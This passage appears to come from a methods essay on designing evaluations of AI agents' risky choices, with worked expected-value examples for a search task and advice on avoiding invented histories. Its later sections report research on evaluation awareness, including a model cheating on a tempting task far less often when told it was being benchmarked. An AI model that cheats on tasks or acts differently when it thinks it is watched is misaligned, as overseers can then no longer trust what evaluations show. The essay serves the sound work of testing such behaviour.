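The agent should know all the odds from the start, and the tools should make real draws at those odds. About 1,600 runs of version 2 will then produce 400 choices, and the other 1,200 will end after a single call. Every run that reaches the choice will have actually faced the risk, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a history for the agent. This doesn't introduce selection bias, because only the draw determines which runs continue.

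The experimenter can also properly test the search agent from the opening example by stating the odds. Suppose the tool is broken with probability 0.2, in which case it never finds anything. A working tool finds something useful in half of all searches. Each search subtracts 1 point, and a useful result adds 14 points and ends the searching.

After four useless results, the probability that the tool works has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, so the next search has a 0.1 chance of success and is worth 1.4 points on average, more than the agent loses by searching. After five, the probability is 1/9, and the next search is worth 14/18, or about 0.78, points, less than the agent loses. An agent that maximises its average score should therefore plan to stop after five useless results, and nothing it sees along the way gives it a reason to change the plan.

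To test plan-keeping, the experimenter asks the agent to set a limit on its searches before the first one, then lets it continue past that limit if it chooses. To test branch independence, the experimenter starts a fresh copy of the agent with a score of −5 and the same number of searches left, and tells it that its tool works with probability 1/9. To test one-shot equivalence, the experimenter asks the agent to choose between complete policies.

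Those policies have to differ enough in average score that a little noise would not make the choice between them close to random. Stopping after five useless results instead of six saves 0.22 points at the moment of decision but only 0.05 points averaged over the whole task, because the agent reaches that point with probability 0.225. A better policy to compare with stopping after five is searching up to 12 times, which averages 7.2 points against 8.3 for stopping after five.

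### Famous experiments, test awareness and invented histories

Bose found that naming an experiment can produce its textbook result in a model that otherwise shows no sign of it. The running example is vulnerable to this because its probabilities, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2, also appear in a well-known problem by Kahneman and Tversky. An evaluator should change them, for instance to a 0.3 chance of surviving and a 0.85 chance of winning, which multiply to 0.255. In separate runs, the evaluator can ask the model whether the task resembles a known experiment. Bose also suggests giving the model the wrong label, though that study did not include this test. If a model changes its choices between lotteries when told that it is in a study of sunk costs, it is responding to what it thinks the experimenter expects.

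Even an unfamiliar gamble looks like a test to an agent. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that a model can notice a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic judged from Mythos 5.2's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema could find little about how those choices had changed. Evidence from other models is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small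 effects on its answers, and other work in which changing its awareness internally shifted its behaviour in either direction. The direction is also hard to predict for gambles, since a model that suspects a test might calculate more carefully, or might gamble freely because actions in a simulation have no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes of other behaviour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats test awareness as something to measure, since an outsider can't remove it. A simple way to measure it is to tell the model about the test in half of the runs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's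 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative.

Suspecting a test affects the comparison of the five versions only if it changes the gaps between them. If a model that suspects a test gambles 10 percentage points more often in every version, the four gaps stay the same. A gap could change if one version looks more artificial than its neighbour, as a pair of bare percentages might beside an agent's request for database access. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gap in informed runs and the gap in uninformed runs takes about 785 runs of each version in each condition, so an evaluator may want to check only the largest gap this way.

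Invented histories are the easiest threat to avoid. A model might notice that it would not have written the turns attributed to it and treat the whole conversation as a trick. Some providers also block invented turns, as Xiao and Yu found with Claude Fable 5. The protocol does not need them if the draws are real and the model writes its own plans. The exception is a plan credited to another assistant, which the evaluator can take from a different run of the same model so that the credit is true.
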